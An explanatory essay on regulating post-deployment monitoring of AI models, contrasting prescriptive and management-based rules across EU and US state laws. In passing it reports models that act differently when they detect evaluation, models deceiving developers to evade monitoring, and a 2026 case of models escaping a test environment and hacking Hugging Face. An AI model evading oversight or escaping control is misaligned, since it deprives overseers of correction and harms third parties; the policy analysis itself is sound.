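# Prescriptive versus management-based rules for monitoring AI models after deployment

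## What are the two kinds of rule, and what would each ask a company to do?

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and analyzing information about how an AI model behaves after its release, how people use it and what effects it has, and acting on the findings. Some companies do this by choice. A government that wants to require it can write two main kinds of rule. A prescriptive rule sets the specific steps, methods, thresholds or deadlines that a company must follow, so the regulator decides what the company must look for and how. A management-based rule leaves those decisions to the company but requires it to plan, run, document and revise its own monitoring system. The regulator then checks that the company has planned properly and, in most versions, that it does what it planned.

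### What monitoring involves

A chatbot might answer most health questions well but occasionally give dangerous advice, such as recommending an adult's dose of a painkiller for a toddler, or telling a user who has just described a heart attack to lie down and wait. The company that made the underlying model is its developer. An organisation that puts the model to use, such as a pharmacy chain with the chatbot on its website, is a deployer. Both would like to know how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice, but they can only find out by checking its answers.

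For *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology read 87 papers and ran three workshops with government and outside experts. They then sorted the targets of monitoring into six groups: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people and the system interact, whether attackers can break or misuse it, whether it complies with the law, and what wider effects it has on society. For the chatbot, this means counting wrong doses, but also noticing when a user coaxes it into explaining how to poison someone, when patients stop seeing a doctor because the chatbot is so agreeable, and when its answers get worse after a software update.

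The work runs in a loop. The company gathers conversation logs, user complaints and reports from deployers. People or software pick out the answers that look dangerous. Somebody then has to decide whether each one is a real error, how bad it is, how often it happens and what causes it. To correct the error, the company could retrain the model, add a filter, change the model's standing instructions or switch off health answers for a while. It then warns the people who may have relied on the bad advice and checks the logs again to see whether the correction worked.

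The later steps are easy to neglect. Participants in workshops run by Rao and colleagues said it was unclear what the plan is once a monitor has detected an anomaly. Stein and Dunlop (2024) write in *Safe beyond sale* that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it is paired with standard corrective actions. They also point out that different parties hold the information about which products and organisations use a model, how people use those products, and what harm results. The developer may know that the pharmacy chain has bought access, and the chain may hold the conversations, but both may be unaware of the overdose, which happens in someone's home.

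Developers catch many faults by testing their models before release, but they can easily miss rare ones. Suppose the chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one in 50,000 health questions. A test of 10,000 questions has about an 82% chance of missing the fault, while a service that receives a million such questions a day will give about twenty dangerous answers. These figures assume that the test questions resemble real ones, but Rao and colleagues stress that developers mostly test in controlled settings, which leave out the variety of real use. They also stress that the same input can produce different outputs on different occasions. Researchers have also found models that can detect when they are being evaluated, so these models may behave differently in tests. Other changes happen only after release, when somebody connects the model to a web browser or when two AI systems start to interact.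 Medicines raise a similar problem, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps tracking the effects of drugs across the population once they are on sale.

### Where each kind of rule takes hold

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) gives the standard account of these rules. It divides any organisation's work into three stages: planning, acting and output. Output includes both the goods a firm sells and the side effects on everyone else, such as pollution or injuries. All regulation ultimately aims to change those side effects, but different kinds of rule intervene at different stages.

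Prescriptive rules, which Coglianese and Lazer called technology-based, target the acting stage by specifying the technology a firm must use or the steps it must take. Performance-based rules target the output stage by setting a measurable result and leaving the means to the firm. For example, a regulation may cap workers' exposure to a chemical and let the employer choose between better ventilation and a different solvent. Management-based rules target the planning stage. They require the firm to study its own risks and write internal rules for controlling them, without specifying the technology or the result.

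The clearest model for a management-based rule is Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a food-safety system that the US Department of Agriculture imposed on meat and poultry plants in 1996. As Coglianese and Lazer describe it, a plant must first list what could contaminate the food at each stage and assess how likely each hazard is. It then identifies the critical control points, where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level, sets a limit for each, and states how and how often it will check that limit. If a check shows that the process has crossed a limit, the plant must find and remove the cause, bring the point back under control, prevent a recurrence and keep the affected food off the market. It must also evaluate whether the whole plan works and keep extensive records. The regulator requires all of these steps, but the plant chooses the limits and the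 equipment. A company could monitor a chatbot's answers in nearly the same way.

Earlier writers called management-based regulation enforced self-regulation, mandated self-regulation, or reflexive, process-based or systems-based regulation. A newer label comes from the National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, in which a committee of experts on high-hazard industries classified rules by whether they command a means or an end, and whether they address one particular pathway to harm (micro) or the whole problem (macro). Under that scheme, a prescriptive rule is "micro-means" and a management-based rule is "macro-means". People sometimes call management-based rules "performance-based", presumably because both kinds leave the firm some freedom. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) singles this out as a mistake. A performance-based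 rule holds the firm to a measured result, which a management-based rule need not do.

### One duty, written three ways

A legislator who wanted a prescriptive rule for the medical chatbot might write this:

> Every day the developer shall randomly select 1,000 conversations that mention a medicine or a symptom. A licensed doctor shall grade each one against the authority's list of errors. The developer shall report within 72 hours any answer likely to cause serious injury, and shall keep all grades for five years.

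An inspector can use dates and records to check whether the company drew 1,000 conversations each day, whether the doctor holds a licence, and how many hours passed between the grade and the report. The inspector doesn't need to ask whether 1,000 was a sensible number, because the legislator has already decided that. The company could meet every term of the rule even if its chatbot gave a potentially fatal answer to a user who asked which wild mushrooms go well with pasta, because the question mentions neither a medicine nor a symptom.

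The performance-based version is much shorter:

> No more than one in 10,000 of the chatbot's answers to health questions shall contain advice likely to cause serious injury.

The inspector can now ignore the company's methods and measure the chatbot. To be 95% confident that the chatbot meets the limit, the inspector would need about 30,000 graded answers, none of them dangerous, and the graders would have to agree on what "likely to cause serious injury" means. Coglianese and Lazer observe that every performance standard depends on the government's ability to measure the output it regulates.

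The management-based version might run:

> The developer shall identify the ways its chatbot could give dangerous medical advice. It shall decide and record how it will detect such advice in use and at what point it will act. It shall follow that plan, find and correct the cause of each failure, and revise the plan at least once a year.

Under a management-based rule, the inspector first checks whether the company's list of dangers includes children's doses, drug interactions, questions in languages other than English, and the mushrooms, and whether the company has a reason for the point at which it has promised to act. The inspector then compares the company's records with its plan. If the plan provides for a weekly review by a pharmacist, there should be records of 52 reviews a year and of how someone fixed any problems they found. The FDA similarly requires juice processors to keep their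 hazard analyses, plans and test records on site, so that its inspectors can judge whether the system is both "properly implemented and effective". Comparing records with a plan is nearly clerical work, but judging the plan takes someone who knows medicine and language models. Even then, in the view of Coglianese and Lazer, what counts as good management stays somewhat open-ended.

Coglianese and Crum sketch a management-based rule for AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*. The company would document its system's uses and goals and the ways the system could fail or do harm, and would follow a repeating plan-do-check-act cycle. It might have to set up channels for users to report harm after release. It might also have to open its documents to regulators or submit its plans and procedures to outside auditors.

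A rule could also simply forbid the harm. In a presentation on regulatory design, Coglianese gives the sample wording "Keep workplace free from recognized hazards". Applied to the chatbot, a general duty like this would make the developer answerable for a poisoned user. It would not require monitoring, though a prudent company would presumably monitor anyway. Such a duty can back up any of the three kinds of rule.

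### A matter of degree

Real rules are seldom purely one kind or the other, and drafters can make a management-based rule as loose or as tight as they like. Coglianese and Lazer compare two American examples. Massachusetts requires firms that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, and its regulations require little more than a "good faith and reasonable effort" to identify and evaluate the options. The federal Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents is far more detailed. A firm's written operating procedures must cover eight listed subjects, from initial startup to equipment inspections, and the firm must give its workers refresher training at least every three years. The three-year deadline is prescriptive, but the rule is management-based overall because the firm still analyses its own hazards and writes its own procedures.

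The drafters could tighten the chatbot rule in the same way. They could list the subjects that every plan must address (doses, pregnancy, emergencies), require a doctor's signature and at least one review a week, and add the 72-hour deadline for reports. The company would still choose how to search the conversations and what error rate should trigger a response. If the drafters fixed those too, the company would still have to do the paperwork of a management-based rule but would have few choices left to make.

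Rules also differ in how firm they are in other ways. A planning mandate requires a firm to draw up a plan, and an implementation mandate requires the firm to carry it out. HACCP contains both, while the Massachusetts law requires only a plan, which firms are free to ignore. Regulators may approve plans in advance, as Canada does for fish processors, or look at them only during inspections, as the United States does.

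Drafters face a trade-off over how detailed to make the criteria. Coglianese and Lazer warn that when criteria are vague, inspectors cannot judge compliance without being arbitrary, and firms can exploit the ambiguity. But very specific criteria take away managers' freedom to fit the system to their own operations, which was the reason for choosing this kind of rule. Drafters can ease this trade-off by keeping the binding rule general and putting the detail in guidance that firms may depart from if they can justify it. The FDA does this for food processors, although such guidance tends to become compulsory in practice.

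Regulators can also combine different kinds of rule. The Department of Agriculture added performance standards for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* to its HACCP requirements. The National Academies found that regulators of high-hazard industries tend to combine management-system rules with rules on specific sources of risk. Coglianese and Crum, who favour the management-based approach for AI, think AI regulation could combine them too. In their example, a regulation could require a chatbot to give a set response, such as the details of a crisis hotline, when a user asks how to harm themselves, while the developer's own system scans for dangers that nobody has yet specified. It therefore makes more sense to classify each duty in a law separately than to classify the law as a whole, and the AI laws now in force need to be classified this way.

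### Two choices that look similar

Either kind of rule can be mandatory or voluntary. Europe's Eco-Management and Audit Scheme and the international standard ISO 14001 both describe environmental management systems in which a firm plans, checks and corrects its own work, and firms don't have to adopt either. Similarly, an AI developer's published monitoring policy may match everything a management-based law would require, but no regulator can penalise the company for dropping it. Coglianese and Lazer suggest that some firms may adopt voluntary schemes mainly for public relations. A prescriptive standard is voluntary when, for example, an industry body recommends an exact test but doesn't require its members to use it.

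The choice between principles and rules is harder to separate from the choice between management-based and prescriptive regulation, because principles and management-based rules both leave the company to work out what to do. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the first choice with driving. A limit of 70 miles an hour is a rule, and an instruction to "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle, which drivers must interpret for themselves. The paper's equivalent principle for the most capable AI systems is that they should be safe and secure. A management-based rule adds obligations that a principle does not. A driver who must keep to a reasonable speed does not have to write a speed plan, log each journey and show the log to an inspector, but a management-based rule would require this. It can also state these obligations very precisely, as the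 eight subjects in the chemical-accident rule show. "Developers shall monitor their models appropriately" is a principle about monitoring. It becomes a management-based rule when the developer must also write down what it takes "appropriately" to mean and be accountable for that document.

Schuett and colleagues treat specificity as a spectrum and say the right point on it may vary between requirements and over time. Specificity may also differ between layers of the same regime. A statute can state a duty in a sentence, a regulation made under it can set out the steps, and a voluntary standard can specify the sampling method. A company's lawyers will read all three, so the statute alone is a poor guide to how much freedom the company has.

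## How detailed are the monitoring duties now in law?

The European Union and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws that require AI companies to look for failures after release, or at least to report them. All of these laws define a reportable incident and set reporting deadlines in hours or days. They are much vaguer about how companies should monitor for incidents. The company usually decides what data to collect, how much of it to read and which findings should cause alarm. The typical law is a management-based rule with a prescriptive reporting duty attached, and in the American states the management-based part hardly mentions monitoring.

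The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or runs a safety component in a lift, and for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. It adds duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The US state laws apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, but most of the duties fall only on "large" ones, with annual revenue above $500 million. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, while New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The last two rows of the table are bills in Congress.

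| Regime | Collecting and analysing data | Reportable incident | Deadline | Contents of the report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Provider's own plan, proportionate to the risk | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Left to guidance | For most provider duties, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
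| EU, models with systemic risk (Code of Practice) | Company's choice from a list of suggested methods | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Dates, harm, chain of events, root cause, response and more | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| California | No method specified | Four types, each tied to death, injury or catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved | $1 million per violation |
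| New York | No method specified | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | No method specified | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Date, why it qualifies, short description | $1 million, then $3 million |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | No method specified | Dangerous behaviour or capabilities, theft of a model, near misses | 7 days | Description, date of discovery, known causes, security implications | $2 million per day |
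| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Minimum framework rules to come by regulation | Four types, three of which need no harm | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Date, why it qualifies, internal use, anything added by regulation | $1 million per day |

### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 72 of the AI Act is close to a pure management-based rule, with both a planning mandate and an implementation mandate. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires each provider (the EU's word for a developer) to set up and document a post-market monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks. The provider must write a monitoring plan and keep it with the system's technical documentation. It must also "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime.

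The data must be good enough for the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The provider decides almost everything else. If the medical chatbot counted as a high-risk system, its provider could have a pharmacist read 1,000 conversations a day, have software scan all of them, or survey the pharmacy chain's staff once a month. The word "actively" presumably rules out waiting for complaints, but the article sets no sample size, error rate or date for a first review. An authority that thought the monthly survey inadequate would have to argue that it was not proportionate to the risk.

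The provider may also depend on deployers for its data, but Article 72 exempts the "sensitive operational data" of law-enforcement deployers. A company that sells face-recognition software to the police may therefore learn less about how it is used than a company that sells exam-grading software to schools, even though a false match could lead to a wrongful arrest.

Article 73, on serious incidents, is much more exact. In the version the EU adopted in 2024, a provider must report an incident to the national authority as soon as it establishes a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the incident and its system. It must normally report no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete. The provider must then investigate,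 assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authority, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

An inspector could check most of this with a calendar. But the deadlines start only when the provider learns of an incident, so they depend on the loosely written monitoring duty in Article 72. If a toddler dies after a parent follows the chatbot's advice, the provider has ten days from learning of the death. If nobody connects the death with the chatbot, and the monthly survey doesn't reach the family, the ten days never start.

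The Commission has been trying to add some detail through guidance. Its draft guidance on Article 73, published on 26 September 2025, is meant to help companies with their reporting duties, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. A Commission list of guidelines in preparation, available on IPEX, the document exchange of the EU's parliaments, includes guidelines on serious incidents and post-market monitoring.

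### How a binding template became guidance

The EU originally intended to be more prescriptive about the monitoring plan. Paragraph 3 of the original *Article 72* required the Commission to adopt an implementing act by 2 February 2026 with "detailed provisions" for a template and a list of the elements every plan must include. The Commission would have drafted the act, which would have been binding law, and a committee of national representatives would have voted on it.

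On 19 November 2025, less than three months before that deadline, the Commission proposed dropping the requirement as part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to make the Act simpler to apply. The February deadline passed while lawmakers were still negotiating whether to drop the requirement. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced Proposal for Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, the Council adopted the regulation on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July.

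Paragraph 3 now requires the Commission to adopt "guidance, including a template" by 2 September 2027. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the opinion of the European AI Board, on which the member states sit. A provider must still have a plan, but it will be able to depart from the template if it can justify its own version under the rest of the article.

The stated reason was flexibility. A summary of the proposal from the Council of the European Union lists "removing a prescription of a harmonised post-market monitoring plan" among the simplifications, along with lighter paperwork for smaller companies. This reasoning has some merit, because high-risk systems range from lift controls to exam-grading software. A single form for all of them would probably have been either very general or full of boxes that most companies had to leave blank.

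There are also arguments against the change. A binding list of elements would have given inspectors in 27 countries the same minimum to check and made providers' plans easier to compare. Small companies would also have known what was enough. Without the list, a provider can write a thin plan and call it proportionate, and the authority has to contest that judgement one company at a time.

Replacing the binding template with guidance is a smaller change than it first appears. The implementing act was to list what a monitoring plan must contain, and such a list need not prescribe methods, as the American chemical-accident rule shows. Article 72 would have been a management-based rule either way, though a tighter one with a binding template. Guidance may also turn out to be firmer than its legal status implies, as the FDA's guidance for food processors did. The binding text also still refers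 to the template in paragraph 4, which lets companies that already run a monitoring system under other EU product law add the AI Act's elements to it, "using the template", provided the result protects people equally well.

Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of Articles 72 and 73 for AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, such as toys and lifts, and says the Omnibus brought this date forward. However, the Omnibus postponed the substantive requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 72 requires providers to monitor whether their systems comply with those requirements. Until they apply, a provider can set up its monitoring system and track performance, but it has no binding standard to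 monitor against.

### General-purpose models in the EU

The models behind the best-known chatbots come under a different part of the Act. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them "without undue delay", but it doesn't specify a number of days or a method. The detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign have to show compliance in some other way.

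The Code comes closer than the other regimes to describing what monitoring might involve. A signatory commits to "appropriate" post-market monitoring to check whether its model's risks are still acceptable and whether it needs to update the model report it gave the EU's AI Office. The Code suggests methods a company could choose from, such as collecting feedback from users, opening an anonymous reporting channel, paying outsiders who find faults, watching public forums and software repositories for signs of misuse, or analysing its logs in ways that protect privacy. The company decides which methods to use and sets its own criteria for an acceptable risk.

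Some parts are firmer. Signatories must give independent evaluators free access to their models after release, with some exceptions, and must update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. The rules on incidents are the most prescriptive. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone can use to run a copy), ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that. The report must cover the chain of events, the root cause and any related patterns that the company's monitoring had picked up, including near misses. Unlike Article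 73, this last requirement links incident reporting to monitoring, because a company with no useful monitoring data would have to leave that item blank.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require corrective measures and impose fines. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, so it must work from the short text of Article 55 and persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate.

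### Three state laws with very little about monitoring

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a capability becomes dangerous and the cybersecurity of unreleased models. Another of the ten, "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents", is the closest thing in the law to a duty to monitor models after release. The word "monitoring" appears in the bill's findings and in its definition of an incident, but not in the duties it places on developers.

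Developers decide what to say on each subject. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Once a developer has published its framework, however, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". A developer that promised to review flagged conversations every day would break the law by skipping a week, but a violation would be hard to prove if it had only promised to review them "as appropriate". The law therefore gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep promises vague. A developer can also change its promises, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

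California's schedule for reports on internal use is also flexible. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months "or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. New York copied this provision but requires its regulator to agree to any other schedule.

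IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that New York's original RAISE Act required developers to adopt safety protocols before release, give them to the authorities, review them every year and disclose incidents within 72 hours. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, bringing the law into line with California's.

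That was an odd way to fix a lack of specificity, since California's law leaves developers to set their own standards. The amended text does list the ten subjects, and the version from the New York State Senate (2026) requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one, while California requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" them. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can also write regulations, for instance to require more information after an incident or to have developers send it their frameworks. New York could therefore become considerably more prescriptive without passing another statute. California's emergency office has the narrower power to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own.

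Illinois adopted the same ten subjects and added an annual independent audit. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The framework duty begins on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the Senate engrossed, does not delay incident reporting in the same way. Under that text, developers would have to report incidents for a year before having to explain how they identify them.

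The resemblance between these laws and what companies were already doing is not a coincidence. SB 53's findings state that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared nine frontier AI policies in *Toward a Federal Framework*. It found that the most demanding state bills failed while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law". California's earlier SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains that requirement.

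### Which failures count as incidents

The three states define a critical safety incident in nearly identical words, and the definition is narrow. It covers:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
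- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

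The toddler's overdose meets none of these conditions. The chatbot was under its developer's control and did not deliberately deceive anyone, and one child died. Even if the developer knew what had happened, it would not have to report the death to California, New York or Illinois. The EU's Code of Practice would give it ten days to report. CSIS concludes that the EU regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any current state law. This difference in scope matters more for monitoring than the difference between 72 hours and 15 days, because a company that designs its monitoring around the American definition has no legal reason to look for wrong doses.

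The definition has already failed to cover an incident closer to what its drafters had in mind. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A model that breaks into another company's computers, injures nobody and does less than a billion dollars of damage falls outside the definition's first three categories. The fourth applies only if the model also deceived its own developer in a way that revealed a greater risk of catastrophe.

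OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it passed, but then wanted a stricter law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In August it said that the state should amend the framework "to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This episode is good evidence of one weakness of prescriptive rules. The legislature listed the failures it expected, and within a year of the law taking effect there was a serious failure that the list did not cover. The episode is weaker evidence against prescriptive reporting duties in general, because a broader list would have caught that failure.

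In all three states, every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only large developers face civil penalties for failing to do so. A company with a very capable model and $400 million in revenue must report, but it faces no fine under the same law if it doesn't.

The laws also differ on when the reporting period begins. California allows 15 days from "discovering" an incident. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when a developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, which makes it harder to postpone the deadline by investigating slowly. None of the three starts the period when a developer should have known about an incident. A company that monitors poorly will discover fewer incidents and so have fewer to report. The only check on this is the company's own framework, which is easy to comply with if it is weak.

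### What the first year of reporting can reveal

SB 53 is the only one of the state laws that has been in force long enough to produce a record, and most of that record is confidential. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a working portal where developers can submit incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk, and members of the public can report incidents. The law exempts all these reports from the California Public Records Act. Only the Attorney General can sue over a violation.

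Outsiders should learn a little more from January 2027, when California's emergency office must begin publishing an annual report with anonymised and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first such report is due in January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. A low count in California will be hard to interpret, because it could mean that serious failures are rare, that companies miss them, or that most failures fall outside the definition, as the Hugging Face hack did. Also by January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must make its first annual recommendations on whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but the law does not require it to review the definition of an incident.

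### Proposals in Congress

No federal law imposes comparable duties on frontier developers. CSIS notes that a presidential order in June 2026 created only a voluntary arrangement for government access to models before release. Two bills from the same summer would go further.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) is almost entirely about reporting. Its sponsor, Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, argued in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the country had "no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong". Developers would have seven days to report incidents to the Secretary of Commerce, and the Act covers a much wider range of events than state laws do. These include a model's attempts to evade oversight, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to other systems, whether or not anyone is hurt. Developers would also have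 to report capabilities such as the ability to speed up attacks on critical infrastructure, even if nobody had used them yet.

The bill's most unusual provision would require developers to report near misses, meaning serious incidents that were "reasonably likely to occur" and that only luck prevented, for example because a user who obtained dangerous instructions had no intention of following them. A company could hardly comply without analysing how people use its model, although the bill does not explicitly require this. In return, no government could use a report's contents to regulate or penalise the company, except to enforce the reporting duty itself or respond to a danger. The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June, as LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) records.

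The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is closer to the state laws. Large developers would have to write, publish and follow a framework, have it audited, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that the June draft had allowed 15 days. The bill also drops the requirement that stolen weights or loss of control cause death or injury to count as an incident. A model that escaped from a test and hacked another company would probably count, though the bill doesn't define "loss of control".

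The FRONTIER Act would also let the government decide how much freedom companies have in their frameworks. Within 180 days, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to issue minimum requirements for every subject a framework covers, including how a developer identifies incidents, and then review them at least once a year. Those regulations could simply require a process, or they could specify a sampling rate. For the largest developers, licensed outside verifiers would also assess the adequacy of "risk-monitoring". Industry has objected mainly to the auditing. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime". LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and a referral to committee on 23 July.

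In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that included mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. Most of these measures would apply before a model's release, but evaluators inside a lab could presumably also check whether its staff read the logs afterwards.

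## When should each kind of rule work, in theory?

Coglianese and Lazer build their theory on the observation that the kind of rule would hardly matter if regulators could gather information, write rules and enforce them without expense or effort. A government with unlimited knowledge could write a prescriptive rule detailed enough to suit every company and update it whenever the technology changed. It could also set an exact price on each harm and let companies respond, or read every company's plan and immediately spot the weak points. Real regulators have small staffs and know less about a factory than the people who run it. Each kind of rule requires the regulator to find out something different, so the choice depends largely on what the regulator can learn easily.

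### Measurement and variety

To enforce a performance-based rule, the regulator has to measure the result or a close proxy for it. For example, a regulator can calculate a power station's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, without putting a detector in the chimney.

To write a good prescriptive rule, the regulator has to know which steps produce the result, and those steps have to work for nearly every company the rule covers. This is easier in a homogeneous industry, where most companies run similar operations and their technology changes little over the years. Differences between companies make it harder, and so do frequent changes in technology. If identical plants all changed their equipment every year, writing rules for them would be nearly as hard as if every plant were different.

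Coglianese and Lazer combine the two conditions like this:

| | Companies are alike and their technology is stable | Companies differ, or their technology keeps changing |
|---|---|---|
| **The result is cheap to measure** | Prescriptive or performance-based rule | Performance-based rule |
| **The result is expensive to measure** | Prescriptive rule | Management-based rule |

Where the result is cheap to measure, a performance-based rule should generally cost less than a prescriptive one, because each company can pick the cheapest method or invent a cheaper one. It still has a drawback in a varied industry, because a uniform limit requires the same result from a company with very high compliance costs as from one that could do far better at little cost.

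In vaccine storage, the result is hard to measure, but clinics do much the same thing. A clinic can't test a dose for potency without using it up. However, most clinics keep the same vaccines in similar fridges, and the manufacturers know which temperatures keep the vaccines potent, so a rule that sets the temperature is easy to write and check.

Management-based rules suit problems where the regulator can neither measure the result cheaply nor name steps that would work everywhere. Coglianese and Lazer's examples include food contamination, worker fatigue and accident prevention. The more companies differ, the more each knows about its risks that the government doesn't, and the more the public could gain from letting companies choose their own methods. But a company that knows more than its regulator may use that knowledge to save money instead.

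Rare disasters are especially hard to regulate by results. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) summarises a workshop at which researchers and officials from a dozen government agencies discussed this problem. Regulators can measure a smokestack's emissions continuously, but they can only predict how often a reactor will melt down. Predictive models can't cover every possible accident, and they depend on assumptions such as how people will react to a fire alarm. A company may also interpret its own model too favourably, which one participant called "legitimate self-delusion".

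The medical chatbot has a milder version of this problem. Checking a limit of one dangerous answer in 10,000 requires grading about 30,000 answers. By the same arithmetic, a limit of one in ten million would require grading about 30 million.

The workshop's participants disagreed about prescriptive rules. One view was that they may be the better choice when a failure would be disastrous and the existing technology works well. Several people replied that a prescriptive rule can be a "fig leaf", because everyone can follow the required steps without anyone knowing how much safety they produce. These views are compatible, because the first applies only where someone has already shown that the technology works.

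### Why the table is not a formula

Coglianese and Lazer say these general considerations hold "all other things being equal". They accept that good management may sometimes achieve more than the available technology, even in an industry where every company is alike. They also say a regulator has to analyse the particular problem before choosing.

They also suggest applying the test to each part of a problem separately. In monitoring, the time between discovering an incident and reporting it is easy to measure, and the same deadline can suit every company. A prescriptive deadline therefore makes sense even if companies need very different methods for finding incidents. So the mixture of exact deadlines and loose monitoring duties in current law is not necessarily muddled drafting.

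The theory has limits that the table doesn't show. It takes the goal of the regulation as given, so a rule can be the most effective one available and still cost more than its benefits are worth. It assumes the government wants what is best for society. It also had little evidence behind it when it appeared. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead searched for systematic studies that compared performance-based rules with other kinds and couldn't find any.

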